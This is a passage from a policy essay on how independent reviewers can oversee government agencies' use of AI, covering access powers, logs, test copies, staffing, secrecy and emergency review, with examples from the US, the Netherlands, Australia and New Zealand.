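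The new overseer would cover all national security AI, whereas the Oversight Board covers only counter-terrorism. It would follow a system from the decision to use it through to later changes, and would examine discrimination as well as privacy. If the risks were too great, it could recommend, but not order, that an agency stop using the system.

Patel and Toomey's proposals on access are more ambitious. The Oversight Board can already see classified documents, question officials and, through the attorney general, subpoena companies. Patel and Toomey would add explicit access to models, their underlying data, and training and testing records. Each agency would also name a senior official to tell the overseer about every existing or planned system. That official would be important because even a reviewer with unlimited access can miss a program nobody mentions.

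Patel and Toomey also wanted the Oversight Board to have far more staff. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 employees, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Counter-terrorism spending was an estimated $175 billion in 2018, so the board cost about seven cents for every $1,000 of the spending it oversaw. All members except the chair worked part-time, and only one had ever served a full six-year term. Patel and Toomey recommended full-time members, some expertise in machine learning, higher salaries for technical staff and a committee of outside experts.

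The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum in January 2025, and more staff would not have prevented that. It still issued reports that year, including one on facial recognition in aviation security, and PCLOB's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Agency Financial Report* calls the year the most productive in its history. But the board could no longer open a review of a new AI system, so the number of reports an overseer publishes is a poor measure of its ability to do its job.

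Patel and Toomey stressed independence but did not propose protecting members from dismissal. The lower courts disagreed about whether the board's founding law already protected them. The district judge inferred that it did from the board's nonpartisan, expert design, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The appeals court suspended that ruling, saying that the president can generally dismiss such officers unless a law clearly provides otherwise, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

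Congress could now write the protection into law, but it might not survive the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling. According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, that ruling gives presidents "unlimited authority" over such dismissals. A safer design would put the overseer in the legislative branch alongside GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed early only by Congress. An overseer that only investigates and recommends does not need executive power. It would still need security clearances from the executive branch, which a hostile administration could delay. Congress could also let the staff open reviews while seats are empty, which would make removing members less effective.

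### Logs, test copies, staff and notice

Even an overseer with full legal powers cannot reconstruct what a model did unless someone kept a log. For each use, the log should record the prompt, the model version, the documents the model used, the output and any changes the user made.

Even simpler logs can be inadequate. The CTIVD, the cleared reviewer for the two Dutch intelligence agencies, examined how they handle bulk datasets and concluded that their records of which employees had access to which data were not good enough to prevent unauthorised use. The responsible ministers promised to extend the logging but said the IT changes would take time, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

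The ministers rejected one recommendation, to create a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together. They argued that datasets with little effect on privacy would then probably come under the strictest rules. This administrative objection is fair, but it does not address the privacy risk of combined data. The CTIVD could only recommend the change.

A reviewer also needs a test copy of the system, separate from live work, so that they can feed it invented messages, change one detail at a time and see whether the output changes. The institution also has to keep old versions. Otherwise, if a supplier replaces the model every month, a reviewer investigating a wrongful detention a year later would be testing different software. Contracts should guarantee a test copy, since the US Air Force has complained that it cannot learn enough about suppliers' proprietary models.

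Some countries already have a legal basis for hands-on testing. The CTIVD has direct access to all relevant systems at the Dutch agencies and can hire outside experts, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). It can also question staff under oath. In the same report, the CTIVD announces an inquiry into the agencies' use of AI and automated data analysis. Direct access is valuable because assurances can be wrong. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's IPCO told the BBC it had been "misled" into changing a draft report and that MI5's assurances were "incorrect".

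Finding staff who can run the tests is probably harder than obtaining the powers. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) has security clearance and can compel witnesses to give sworn evidence. Its office completed 74 inspections in the year to June 2025, but slow security clearances and a competitive job market kept it below its planned size, according to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). It plans to improve its staff's technical literacy because the agencies it oversees are using more AI (IGIS, 2025). The US Justice Department's inspector general found a related problem at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, where many people with the right technical skills fail background checks, Biometric Update reported. An overseer could partly solve this by having uncleared specialists build the tests on public data and cleared staff run them.

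Overseers also need notice of incidents and new systems. The Australian agencies reported 42 compliance incidents to IGIS in 2024–25, and the Dutch agencies reported several of their own failures with bulk data. However, all but one of the national delegations in interface's survey said nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for commercial data. Self-reporting also covers only failures an agency has noticed, so it complements testing but cannot replace it.

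New Zealand has gone further than most countries in publishing a review of its intelligence agencies' secret use of AI. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises a classified review of the two agencies by Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. He found that they had been cautious and did not rely on AI outputs for decisions. They used AI for tasks such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts. These findings are reassuring, though software that sorts data can still leave out something important.

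Horsley also found that guidance on AI tools was scattered across the agencies' document systems, and that there were some gaps in how the agencies described risks. The agencies' expert group is responsible for creating a central register, and Horsley has begun discussing with the agencies how to build independent oversight into new systems. Early adoption is a good time to do this because adding logs later can mean rebuilding the software. His public summary describes checks of policies and records but no tests of a model, so New Zealand has built more capacity to find AI systems than to measure how well they work.

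Overseers are also sharing methods. FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* records that reviewers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States compared their approaches to AI in October 2025. Britain's technical advisers led a session on the risks of language models. The council also has a technology network. European state auditors coordinated their work on civilian government AI in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Small offices could save money by sharing test methods and invented test data, which need not reveal any country's secrets.

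### Would outside review threaten independence?

Judges, central banks and parliaments worry that outside reviewers could put pressure on their decisions. Reviewers can avoid much of this danger by testing the AI tools without examining the decisions.

Experts could test a judgment-drafting tool by taking several hundred closed cases, swapping the descriptions of the parties and checking whether the drafts change when they shouldn't. They would not need to know which judges use the tool or what those judges have decided with it. A body with a judicial majority and an outside expert, like Luxembourg's mixed authority, could receive the results and decide whether courts keep the tool. Testing on a fixed timetable would stop a minister from ordering a test just after an unwelcome ruling. A central bank could let outsiders test a forecasting model on old data in the same way.

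Such a test would miss much of how people use the tool. A judge may sign every draft unread, or keep rewording a question until the software gives the answer he or she wants. A peer body could investigate that, but it might be lenient with a colleague.

### Would it expose secrets?

A list of an agency's AI systems could help its enemies, and each added reviewer could leak it. The usual safeguard is to publish the main findings and put the secret details in a sealed annex. The CTIVD did this in a 2025 report on how the Dutch domestic intelligence agency had handled its security duties in connection with a suspected leak. The suspects were two people who had worked for the national counter-terrorism coordinator, who does not oversee the agencies. One case does not prove that overseers won't leak, but a few reviewers add little to the number of people who already have access.

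The public cannot check whether the summary is fair if the annex is sealed. The agencies also influence what becomes public. In Australia, each agency confirms that the parts of the annual report about it will not harm security. According to IPCO, the advice of Britain's technology panel is often too sensitive to publish.

Some secrecy is probably unnecessary. Patel points out that the US government has released redacted surveillance court opinions about programmes it had long kept hidden. An independent judge could decide disputes over what to release, although agencies would still know far more than the judge about the harm a release might cause.

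### Would it slow urgent work?

Outside approval can take too long in an emergency, such as the search for a kidnapped hostage. Review after the event partly solves this problem. British law already allows it for urgent surveillance warrants. An agency can start at once with a minister's approval, and a judicial commissioner must decide within three working days whether to confirm it. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

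An agency could use an AI tool in an emergency on similar terms. It would preserve the logs, notify its reviewer within days and stop using the tool unless the reviewer confirmed the permission. An automatic end date matters because a temporary exception can easily become routine.

But later review cannot undo an air strike and can only partly make up for a wrongful detention. Agencies can reduce the risk of such harm by testing tools well before an emergency, and a crisis does not excuse having skipped those tests. Early testing does not help when an agency first obtains a tool during the crisis, or when a supplier has just replaced the version that passed.
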